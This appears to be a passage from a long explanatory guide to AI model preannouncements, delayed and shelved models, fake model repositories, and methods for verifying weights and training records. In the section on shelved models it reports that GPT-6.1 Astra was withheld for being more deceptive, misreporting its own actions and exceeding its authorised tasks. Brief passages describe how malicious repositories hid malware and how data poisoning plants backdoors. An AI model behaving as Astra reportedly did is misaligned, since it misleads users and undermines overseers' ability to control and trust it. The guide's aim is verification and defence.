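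It is easy to extend this rule to a product that may not arrive. Suppose a translation agency can adopt an existing model that would save it €10,000 every six months. A developer has announced a better one for six months from now, which would save €26,000 in the same time. The agency would have to retrain its staff and rebuild its software around whichever model it chose, so it can't afford to switch within the year. If it buys now, it saves €20,000 over the year. If it waits and the new model arrives, it saves €26,000, but if the new model doesn't arrive, it has to buy the old one after all and saves only €10,000. With a probability p that the model arrives on time, the expected saving from waiting is

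€10,000 + p × €16,000.

This is more than €20,000 only if p is above 62.5%. At 80%, the agency should wait, since it can expect to save €22,800. At 50%, it should buy, since it could expect to save only €18,000 by waiting.

Even if the new model is certain to come, if it takes nine months the agency has only three months left to use it and saves €13,000, much less than it would save by buying now. Waiting would look better over a longer period, because the agency would have more time to benefit from the improvement.

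The harm in this example depends heavily on how hard it is to switch models. A person who pays for a chatbot by the month can use the old model today and move to the new one when it appears, so an announcement that turns out to be false does them little harm. The agency, or a hospital that has tested one model for a year before letting doctors use it, has much more to lose.

### When an announcement deserves belief

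The agency still needs a value for p, and the developer's announcement may or may not help. Suppose half of all developers in this position are on schedule. If every developer announces the same date whether it is on schedule or not, the announcement carries no information and p stays at 50%. But if only a quarter of the developers who are behind schedule make the announcement, then

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%,

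and the agency should wait. The announcement is useful here even though some developers who make it are bluffing.

Choi and colleagues argue that a developer has a reason to admit its product is disappointing when it will have another product to sell later, because buyers will remember whether its last claim was true. In a single sale, every developer wants buyers to wait, and announcements are free to make, so buyers should ignore them.

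In an invented example, a developer knows that its coming product is weak. If it claims that the product is excellent, it gains 1,000 extra buyers at $50 profit each, or $50,000. The buyers then find out, and 750 fewer people wait for its next product, which will bring $100 per buyer if it is good and $50 if it is weak. A developer with a 90% chance of making a good one expects $95 per buyer, so lying would cost it $71,250 later and it should tell the truth. A developer with a 20% chance expects only $60 per buyer, so lying costs it $45,000, which is less than it gains. Lying is profitable only when the chance of making a good next product is below one in three.

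In the full model, buyers work out where this line falls and discount the claims accordingly. Choi and colleagues prove that, despite the lies, buyers are then better off on average than if the government banned preannouncements. The proof assumes that buyers understand the developer's incentives and that one person's purchase doesn't affect anybody else. It therefore doesn't cover Farrell and Saloner's stranded customers, which is why Choi and colleagues warn against approving every preannouncement.

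The model also implies that a developer's claim about its last product is worthless, because the developer has no later sales to protect. Companies seldom know which product will be their last, but a start-up that is running out of money may be fairly sure.

The developer in the model knows how good its product will be when it announces it. This assumption fits AI badly, because a developer that hasn't trained its AI system yet can forecast the loss but not most of the skills. Honest developers will therefore get some of their claims wrong, and buyers who treat every wrong claim as a lie will punish honest developers too.

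### Two promises that developers kept

Mistral, a French developer, put Mistral Large 4 online as a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. That was two days later than the date given in some press reports, but it is fairer to judge the release by Mistral's own wording.

The downloadable model matched what had been promised, though a customer might not have expected one restriction from the phrase "open weights". Anyone may adapt the model and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active.

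Mistral made this promise about a model that was already trained and answering queries, so the main remaining risk was that it would decide not to go ahead. The Marin project took a bigger risk. At the start of pretraining, it announced the model's size, 535 billion parameters, and a finishing date for the run. Pretraining finished nearly four weeks early.

OpenAI released its 2025 open-weight model later than planned. On 31 March, Sam Altman announced that the company planned to release a language model with open weights and reasoning ability "in the coming months", its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI also asked developers what they wanted from it. In June, Altman delayed the release until later in the summer, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. He then planned to launch it in mid-July, but on 11 July he postponed it again,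 without a new date, for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once it had released them.

OpenAI used part of the time to test how dangerous malicious users could make the model. Its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version didn't reach the company's "High" level of risk. On 5 August OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under an Apache 2.0 licence.

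OpenAI released the model about three weeks after the mid-July date. It was hardly late by the original announcement, because four months is a reasonable reading of "the coming months". OpenAI deserves credit for delivering what it described, but it had described the model in general terms, without a size or scores, so very little in the announcement could turn out to be wrong.

### Models that developers trained and withheld

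When Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which it said was still in training. Meta described Behemoth as a mixture of experts with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. It reported scores of 95.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several such tests.

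In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release from early summer to autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had not released it because of poor internal results, and that leaders of the company's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning it. Meta never released Behemoth, and its next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

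Meta's loss was large. The company reported that the Llama 4 training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on that much, the compute rule gives 6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute used for the largest K2 model. Some of the work was still useful, since Meta had used Behemoth as a "teacher" whose outputs helped to train the smaller Maverick.

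Meta's original claims may all have been true. Nobody outside the company could test the checkpoint that earned the scores, and a model can do well on published science questions but still disappoint its users. But a customer who put off a purchase because of those scores gained nothing by waiting.

Google showed Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual developer conference in May 2026 and promised it for June. According to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the model's programming ability was below expectations. In late June Google added more programming examples to the training data. When that didn't help enough, it restarted training. In its public statement, Google confirmed only that it was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners.

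In July the model appeared on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and disappeared about half an hour later. On 11 August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved the model, and expected the company to start promoting the Gemini 4 series early to fill the gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). By then Google had fallen to eighth among AI laboratories on one widely used index. The shelving was SemiAnalysis's inference, not a Google announcement. The prediction about Gemini 4 held up fairly well, as Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access.

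If Google did restart training, the name "Gemini 3.5 Pro" referred to at least two sets of weights in three months, and the model the audience saw in May may not be the one Google gave up on.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI said publicly that it was shelving the model for safety reasons. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had changed the plan because of internal tests. According to Rai's (2026) summary of the report in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first.

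Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. That may be part of the explanation, because a model rewarded for finishing difficult jobs may learn to keep going when it should stop and ask. The model would have looked ready for release to anyone who saw only its completion rate.

OpenAI could still release the shelved model's weights, either as Astra or under another name. Mint describes the company as working on safety before it releases Astra or later models.

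### Late, different or never trained

Customers can't use a model that its developer trained and withheld, or one that was never trained, but a regulator should care a great deal about the difference. Fenrua's Mosaic has no trained weights, so nobody can steal it, use it or release it at short notice. GPT-6.1 Astra exists on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI has to guard it and can use it internally, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus.

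Some models are released late, some are misdescribed when announced, and some are both. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, and planned to release a small version around the end of January and the full one shortly afterwards. The small version came out on 31 January. On 12 February, Altman said OpenAI would make the full o3 part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision on 4 April, and o3 came out on 16 April.

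The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, found that the December version scored 75.7% at the cheaper of two settings and the released version scored 53% at the medium setting. It also reported that OpenAI had confirmed the two were different models. Developers often adjust a model between its first demonstration and its release, and the later o3 was probably a more practical product, but people who had waited for a model with the December scores didn't get one.

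A model can also arrive on time and not match its description. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it quoted a high rating from LMArena (now Arena) for an "experimental chat version" that it hadn't released. Meta included that label, but many readers thought the rating was for the released model. The released version ranked about 32nd when the site tested it.

| Model | Stage when announced | Claim | What the developer delivered | Delay |
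|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Trained, December 2024 | Release soon after January 2025; 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | A different version, which scored 53% at medium | About two months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Planned, March 2025 | Open weights and reasoning, "in the coming months" | Two such models, August 2025 | About three weeks after the mid-July date |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | In training, April 2025 | Nearly 2 trillion parameters; better than three rivals on several tests | No public model | Never released |
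| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Previewed, May 2026 | Release in June 2026 | No public model; reportedly shelved | Missed June; no new date |
| Marin 535B | Training about to start or just started, August 2026 | 535 billion parameters; pretraining finished by 1 December | Pretraining finished on 5 November | None; early |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Trained and in internal tests, September 2026 | Release in October 2026 | No public model; shelved on safety grounds | Shelved before the date |
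| Mistral Large 4 | Trained and in preview, October 2026 | Weights by the end of October | Weights on 29 October | None |

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Four of these seven models reached the public or finished on schedule. That fraction doesn't show how often announced models do so, because the cases were chosen for being well documented and for illustrating different outcomes. Another selection, such as the last seven models from one careful company, could give a different fraction.

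Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many announced AI models were delivered. The older software figures are a poor substitute. One is the 47% from Bayus, Jain and Rao. Others come from a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm. It found that 84% missed their deadline, exceeded their budget or lacked some of the planned features, and that developers cancelled more than 30% before completion. Many of those projects were probably internal systems that nobody had announced publicly, and training a neural network goes wrong in different ways from writing conventional software.

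A proper count would have to record each announcement on the day it appears, before anyone knows the outcome. A later search would find the famous failures and the models people now use, but miss many that small companies quietly deleted from their websites. The count would also need rules for vague claims. A model promised "in the coming months" can't be called late until long after the announcement, and a claim like "our most capable yet" is hard to prove wrong. Even then the result would be rough. If ten of 50 announcements failed, the rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

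Such a count should also separate failures by reason. A developer that misses three dates because its engineers are too optimistic would have the same failure rate as one that withholds three models because they failed safety tests, but customers should draw opposite conclusions about how far to trust them.

### The case for speaking early

Hoxmeier (2000), in *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation*, writes that software companies have to weigh the benefit of informing the market against the damage from broken promises.

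Announcing a model before its release gives customers time to plan. All the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight specialised chips, which many organisations would have to order or rent. A company that tried the preview on 6 October had three weeks to find out whether the model suited its work and to arrange the hardware. If developers could announce only models that people can already download, the company would have started on 29 October.

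In its antitrust case against IBM, the US government accused the company of announcing its System/360 computers too early in order to hold on to customers. Economists on IBM's side argued that truthful advance information can only help competition, and that a firm known for false announcements would soon lose its customers' trust. The first claim is too strong, given Farrell and Saloner's result, and the second overstates how quickly a bad reputation would stop liars, since some firms in Choi and colleagues' model lie anyway. But the economists' main point is sound for buyers who can switch easily.

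Early notice also gives outsiders a chance to object. After OpenAI announced its open-weight model, security researchers had four months to argue about whether the company should release it and what it should test first. Objections after the release on 5 August would have been too late, because anyone could already have copied the weights.

Announcing a model early also lets outsiders notice if it is cancelled and ask why, as they could when Anthropic's promise of Claude 3.5 Opus disappeared. A company that says nothing until release day can train a model, discover that it deceives users, and shelve it without the public or other developers learning of the problem. A clear statement that a model isn't coming also helps people recognise a fake repository that claims to hold its weights.

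### The danger of punishing cancellation

Requiring developers to always deliver the AI models they announce would be a bad rule, even though broken promises hurt customers, because developers often learn the most important facts about a model after announcing it.

Suppose a developer has promised a model for October and finds in September that it sometimes ignores its limits. The developer estimates a 2% chance that releasing it will lead to an incident costing the company $5 billion, for an expected cost of $100 million. Withholding the model would lose $60 million in sales, so the company withholds it. But if customers and investors punish any cancelled promise, whatever the reason, and this costs the company another $80 million, withholding the model costs $140 million. The company then does better financially by releasing it, even though the model is just as dangerous. The calculation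 leaves out the harm to everyone else, which in a serious incident could be much greater than $5 billion.

Investors already penalize companies somewhat for delays. In 1997 Hendricks and Singhal studied 101 firms that had missed the date for a new product, and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about 4% on 16 July 2026 amid the reports about Gemini 3.5 Pro, although a single day's fall can have other causes. Investors may be right to value a company less when its products are late, but they would do harm if they treated a developer that has built a model and won't release it the same as one that can't build it.

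A developer can reduce the penalty by making its promise conditional from the start, for example by saying that the model will come out in October if it passes certain tests. Anthropic's statement that its postponed pretraining run will start in January only if the company is satisfied is also conditional, but without specified tests. A customer who reads a conditional promise knows that p is less than one and can keep the old supplier for another quarter. If the condition isn't met, the developer can withhold the model without breaking its promise.

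A company with a weak model may claim to be holding it back for safety rather than admit that it can't write programs as well as its rivals. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra is more believable than most because it was unflattering. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, not that it was too powerful to release. That was an embarrassing admission about a product designed to work without supervision.

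Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's safety explanation for scrapping the launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal's report didn't identify them. If OpenAI had named those evaluations and their pass marks when it set the October date, customers would have known what the release depended on. The company would also have found it harder to lower the marks in September or to invent a safety problem to excuse a disappointing model.

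## How to check a claim before and after the weights appear

Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the company kept the model and most of the test results private. But most announcements contain something a reader can check, and readers can check more once the weights are out. The early checks are worth doing first, since they take minutes and often make the later ones unnecessary.

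### Before release

A reader should first check the publisher. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and give a repository a famous model's name, so the account matters more than the name. It is safest to follow the link from the developer's own website. An official register can help when the company is unfamiliar. Fenrua Labs, for example, prints its Australian company number on the Mosaic page, so a reader can look it up. A valid entry would show that the company exists, but not that it can afford to train a model with 527 billion parameters.

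The next step is to find the original statement, because summaries lose qualifications, as they did with the advertising decision about Apple's Siri. If a story isn't based on a public statement, as with the reported shelving of Gemini 3.5 Pro, the reader should note that. Saving a dated copy of the page also helps, because developers edit their plans.

The reader can then choose one of the five status words: planned, in training, trained, evaluated or released. If the statement is ambiguous, the earliest stage that fits is the safer choice.

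The next step is to list the repository's files. *GPT-5.6*, a joke repository on Hugging Face by someone with no connection to OpenAI, offers only a description, which gives the number of parameters as zero. According to that description, a real language model's repository would typically contain configuration files, tokenizer files, numbered weight files ending in ".safetensors" and an index to them. A reader should look for these in the repository's own file list, since anyone can type a filename into a description. A reader should also check the file sizes, because a few kilobytes can't hold billions of parameters. Some pages carry a notice that the weights are still uploading, but this is only a plan until the files appear.

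Finally, the reader can split the announcement into separate claims and label each one.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Mosaic will have 64 stages | The developer intended this on that date |
| Forecast | Marin's 129B model will reach a loss of 2.252 | The developer's method gave this number; the result will test the method |
| Internal result | OpenAI's models passed 87% of OpenAI's own test prompts | The developer reports this score on a test that it chose |
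| Independent result | ARC Prize scored the released o3 at 53% | Somebody else got this score from that version, at that setting |

Suppose a company announces that "Nova, our 400-billion-parameter flagship, beats every rival at programming and arrives this spring". The spring release is a plan whether or not Nova exists yet. If nobody has trained Nova, its size is also a plan, and "beats every rival" is at best a forecast. If the company has trained and tested it, the parameters can be counted and the comparison is an internal result.

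### Repositories that borrow a famous name

The joke page wastes a few minutes of a visitor's time, but criminals use the same trick to spread malware. The security company HiddenLayer documented one case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May 2026. It imitated Privacy Filter, a real model that OpenAI had released. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the genuine model card, but added an instruction to run a small program.

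The program first showed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then ran a function, named as if it verified a checksum, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows computers, this led to further downloads, ending with a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command at any time without touching the repository.

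In under 18 hours, the page had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, and it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Hugging Face removed the repository. Six other repositories under a linked account, one of them named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro, contained a nearly identical program.

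Popularity is also easy to fake on GitHub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 campaign whose accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars.

Anyone who doubted the fake Privacy Filter could compare it with OpenAI's real one. A model whose weights haven't been released has no genuine repository to compare against, which makes its name useful as bait. ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps* describes fake projects with names such as "GPT-6 Astra" and "GPT-5.6 Sol". Each download installed the genuine ChatGPT or Claude app along with a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

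Real leaks make such offers more believable. When Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, copies appeared in thousands of GitHub repositories within hours, according to Trend Micro.

If a developer hasn't announced a download, it is safest to assume that any repository offering the weights is fake or stolen, and not to run anything in it. The joke page also warns against repositories that require the setting "trust_remote_code=True", which can let the uploader's code run on the user's computer. Loading some older weight formats can also run code. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and their labels.

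### Fixing a text with a hash

To get credit for a forecast, a developer has to show that it came before the result. The simplest way is to publish the forecast in advance, as Marin does. A developer who wants to keep the text private for a while can publish a hash commitment instead.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated code. The code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25.

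The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer saves the finished document as a file and keeps that exact file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256 and notes the 64 characters.
3. It publishes them, with a date, somewhere that it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a public ledger.
4. When it releases the document, anyone can hash the file again and compare the two codes.

Hashes are easy to publish in the wrong place. Fenrua Labs includes a list of hashes with the Mosaic documents, and a reader can check every listed file with one command, which catches damaged downloads. But the list is in the same repository as the documents, so Fenrua could replace both together. A dated copy of the list held by someone else would let readers detect the change.

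A short or predictable text needs extra protection. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of "The final loss will be 2.252." A rival who guesses the wording can hash all thousand versions from 2.000 to 2.999 and see which one matches, which takes a laptop less than a second. To prevent this, the developer joins a long secret random value r to the text before hashing:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ text)

Here c is the published code and ‖ means "followed by". If r has 256 random bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The developer later reveals both r and the text so others can repeat the calculation. The developer can't switch to another forecast by picking a new r, because that would require two inputs with the same hash.

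A matching hash shows that the text existed by the published date and hasn't changed since, but not that the text is true or that anyone followed it when training a model. Fenrua says its design fingerprints "identify controlled design records only". The company could hash the Mosaic plan and then train a completely different network.

A dishonest developer could also publish a hundred hashed forecasts, one for each loss from 2.201 to 2.300, and reveal only the one that came true. Readers should therefore ask how many forecasts the developer hashed.

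The same method works for weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast version that cuts each table of numbers into chunks, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the list of results. If a developer published such a hash next to its benchmark scores and later released the weights, anyone could check whether the scores belonged to the released file. This would have made it obvious that the highly rated chat version of Llama 4 Maverick was different from the released one. The developer would have to hash the weights in the format it released, because converting them to another number format changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically.

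### Checking released weights

Once the weights are published, a reader can check the architecture plan in a few minutes. A safetensors file begins with a table of contents that gives the name, shape and number format of every tensor, or grid of numbers. A program can read this part without loading the model. The configuration file should agree with the table of contents, but the table is better evidence because an uploader can edit the configuration without changing the weights.

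The design record for Mosaic lists 7,170 tensors. The vocabulary table should have 196,608 rows of 12,288 numbers, or 2.42 billion parameters. The network would use this table both to read tokens and to predict them, so counting it twice would make the total 2.42 billion too high. Fenrua plans to use its own file format, so outsiders would need a program that can read it to check these figures.

A developer can honestly depart from its plan if it discloses the change. Marin, for example, changed the network of its 32B model halfway through training for good reasons and explained them.

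An untrained network can also have the right shapes, so the next check is the network's loss on ordinary text. An untrained network with Mosaic's vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.2, and a trained one should have a much lower loss. The weights could also be another developer's model under a new name. Large networks that start from different random weights have very little in common when compared weight by weight, so if long stretches of weights match those of a known model, the uploader probably copied or adapted that model.

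Even a working model can carry malware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that security researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers added a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights. Software that loads models ignores this part, so the model ran normally. The attackers also changed the template that formats conversations so that every answer began with a command to extract and start the hidden program. The user still had to run that command. A size check can reveal the hidden program, because the weights' shapes and number formats determine how much space they should take up, and a lot of extra data after them is suspicious.

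Behavioural tests come after these checks. An outsider can repeat the developer's benchmarks with the same prompts and settings, then try new questions that can't have been in the training data. Small differences in score mean little. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points. To check rules of conduct, outsiders can use compliance tests like those run on the Model Spec.

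### Showing which data and steps were used

Having the weights isn't enough to check every claim. A developer may say that it left the benchmark questions out of the training data, or that it started from random weights rather than another company's model. Nobody can recover a full list of training texts from the finished weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof-of-training-data", in which the developer gives an auditor a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the proposal combines tests that need less.

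A developer could claim that its "random" starting weights happened to be almost identical to the finished model, or design fake data that led to the right result. To rule this out, the developer hashes every item of training data before training begins, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single letter of the data, the starting weights and the order both change, and the old checkpoints no longer fit.

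The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint really came from the stated data. Models predict text that they have just trained on slightly better than similar text that they haven't seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. For a text d and weights W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.10 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on the data the developer claims to have used between them falls from 3.10 to 3.02. M, the gap between the two losses, then rises from 0 to 0.08, as expected if the model trained on that data. If the developer invented the second checkpoint, M probably won't rise this way.

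To check a suspicious segment, the auditor restarts training from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Hardware rounds numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to allow some error.

The researchers tried several ways of faking a training record for a small model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion training tokens. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having been trained on the earlier data. When they interpolated fake checkpoints between two real ones, the loss looked normal but the fake checkpoints failed the memory test.

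Secretly added data was harder to catch. The memory test missed it because the auditor can't test texts that nobody has disclosed. Repeating the affected segment revealed it, even when the extra data made up only 5% of the segment and came from a different source. But an auditor still has to choose the right segment to repeat.

The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute when the auditor samples 1% of the data. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating each one would add about 5.6%.

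Choi and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their method. It can miss small additions, including the few documents that might plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance. This is a serious gap because much of an assistant's behaviour comes from that stage.

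They also did not claim a mathematical proof. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) had already shown that cheaters could forge an earlier scheme's records with little computation, and argued that a provably secure version would need a better theory of how training works.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Governments might use similar methods to verify a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust, so that secrets would stay there. It also suggests having chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they hold, a method it estimates is one to five years away.

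Several newer methods deal with choosing which parts of a training run to check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer hashes its checkpoints and records the result on a public ledger. A random number, such as one from the ledger's next entry, then determines which segments to repeat, so the developer can't know beforehand which ones have to be genuine. If it faked 20 of 100 segments, an auditor who checked 10 at random would catch at least one fake about 90% of the time. If it faked only one, the chance would be 10%. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, also uses sealed logs of the run to help choose which parts to repeat.

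In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeat about 1% of the steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. They found that the 2023 memory test couldn't reliably detect added data, while their method almost always detected amounts large enough to poison a model. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, a developer who tampers with 500 steps has a 99.3% chance of being caught, but one who tampers with a single step will usually escape this check.

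The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption because the developer has full control of the machines.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rounding problem, which arises because different chips add the same numbers in different orders. A team at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every calculation in pretraining a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can now repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same numbers, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for any error.

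This made training about five times as expensive as with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, the team used far less text than a similar model's developers did, and the team's model does worse on benchmarks. At 4.7 million tokens per step, training on 400 billion tokens takes about 85,000 steps. That is too many for one person to check, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few each. Until somebody repeats a step, outsiders have only Gensyn's hash for it.

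A developer might also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about a model without revealing its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of single answers, of training steps, and of a model's loss on inputs chosen by an auditor. The last kind looks promising for closed models, because the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of training. Proving every training step is much slower. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 10 billion parameters could need about a quarter of an hour per step, and training could take hundreds of thousands of steps.

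Even a perfect record of the files used in training reveals little about where they came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that many widely used datasets have missing or ambiguous licence information. Fenrua would therefore still need its list of sources and rights.

### Three claims, rewritten

For Mosaic, the publisher is a named company, the statement is first-hand and the status is "planned", so every figure is a plan. A careful reader could repeat this:

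In July 2026 Fenrua Labs published a design for a language model with a target of about 527 billion parameters. The lab had not trained the model, and by early August it no longer considered the architecture settled.

Anthropic's postponed model has no public name, files or scores. The first-hand sources, the company's prospectus and Amodei's essay, contain a plan for January and a report of a decision that outsiders can't check. "Anthropic has stopped training" would be wrong, because smaller research continues, and giving the model a name would be guesswork. The sentence could be:

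Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work.

If Anthropic announces in January that the run has begun, the status becomes "in training, according to Anthropic". An evaluator with access to the company's records could remove "according to Anthropic".

Meta's scores for Llama 4 Behemoth are internal results from an unfinished model:

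In April 2025 Meta reported that Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, had scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond. Meta never released the model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

The published scores for Open-1B also come from its developer, but Gensyn has released the weights, so anyone who doubts a score can run the benchmark again.
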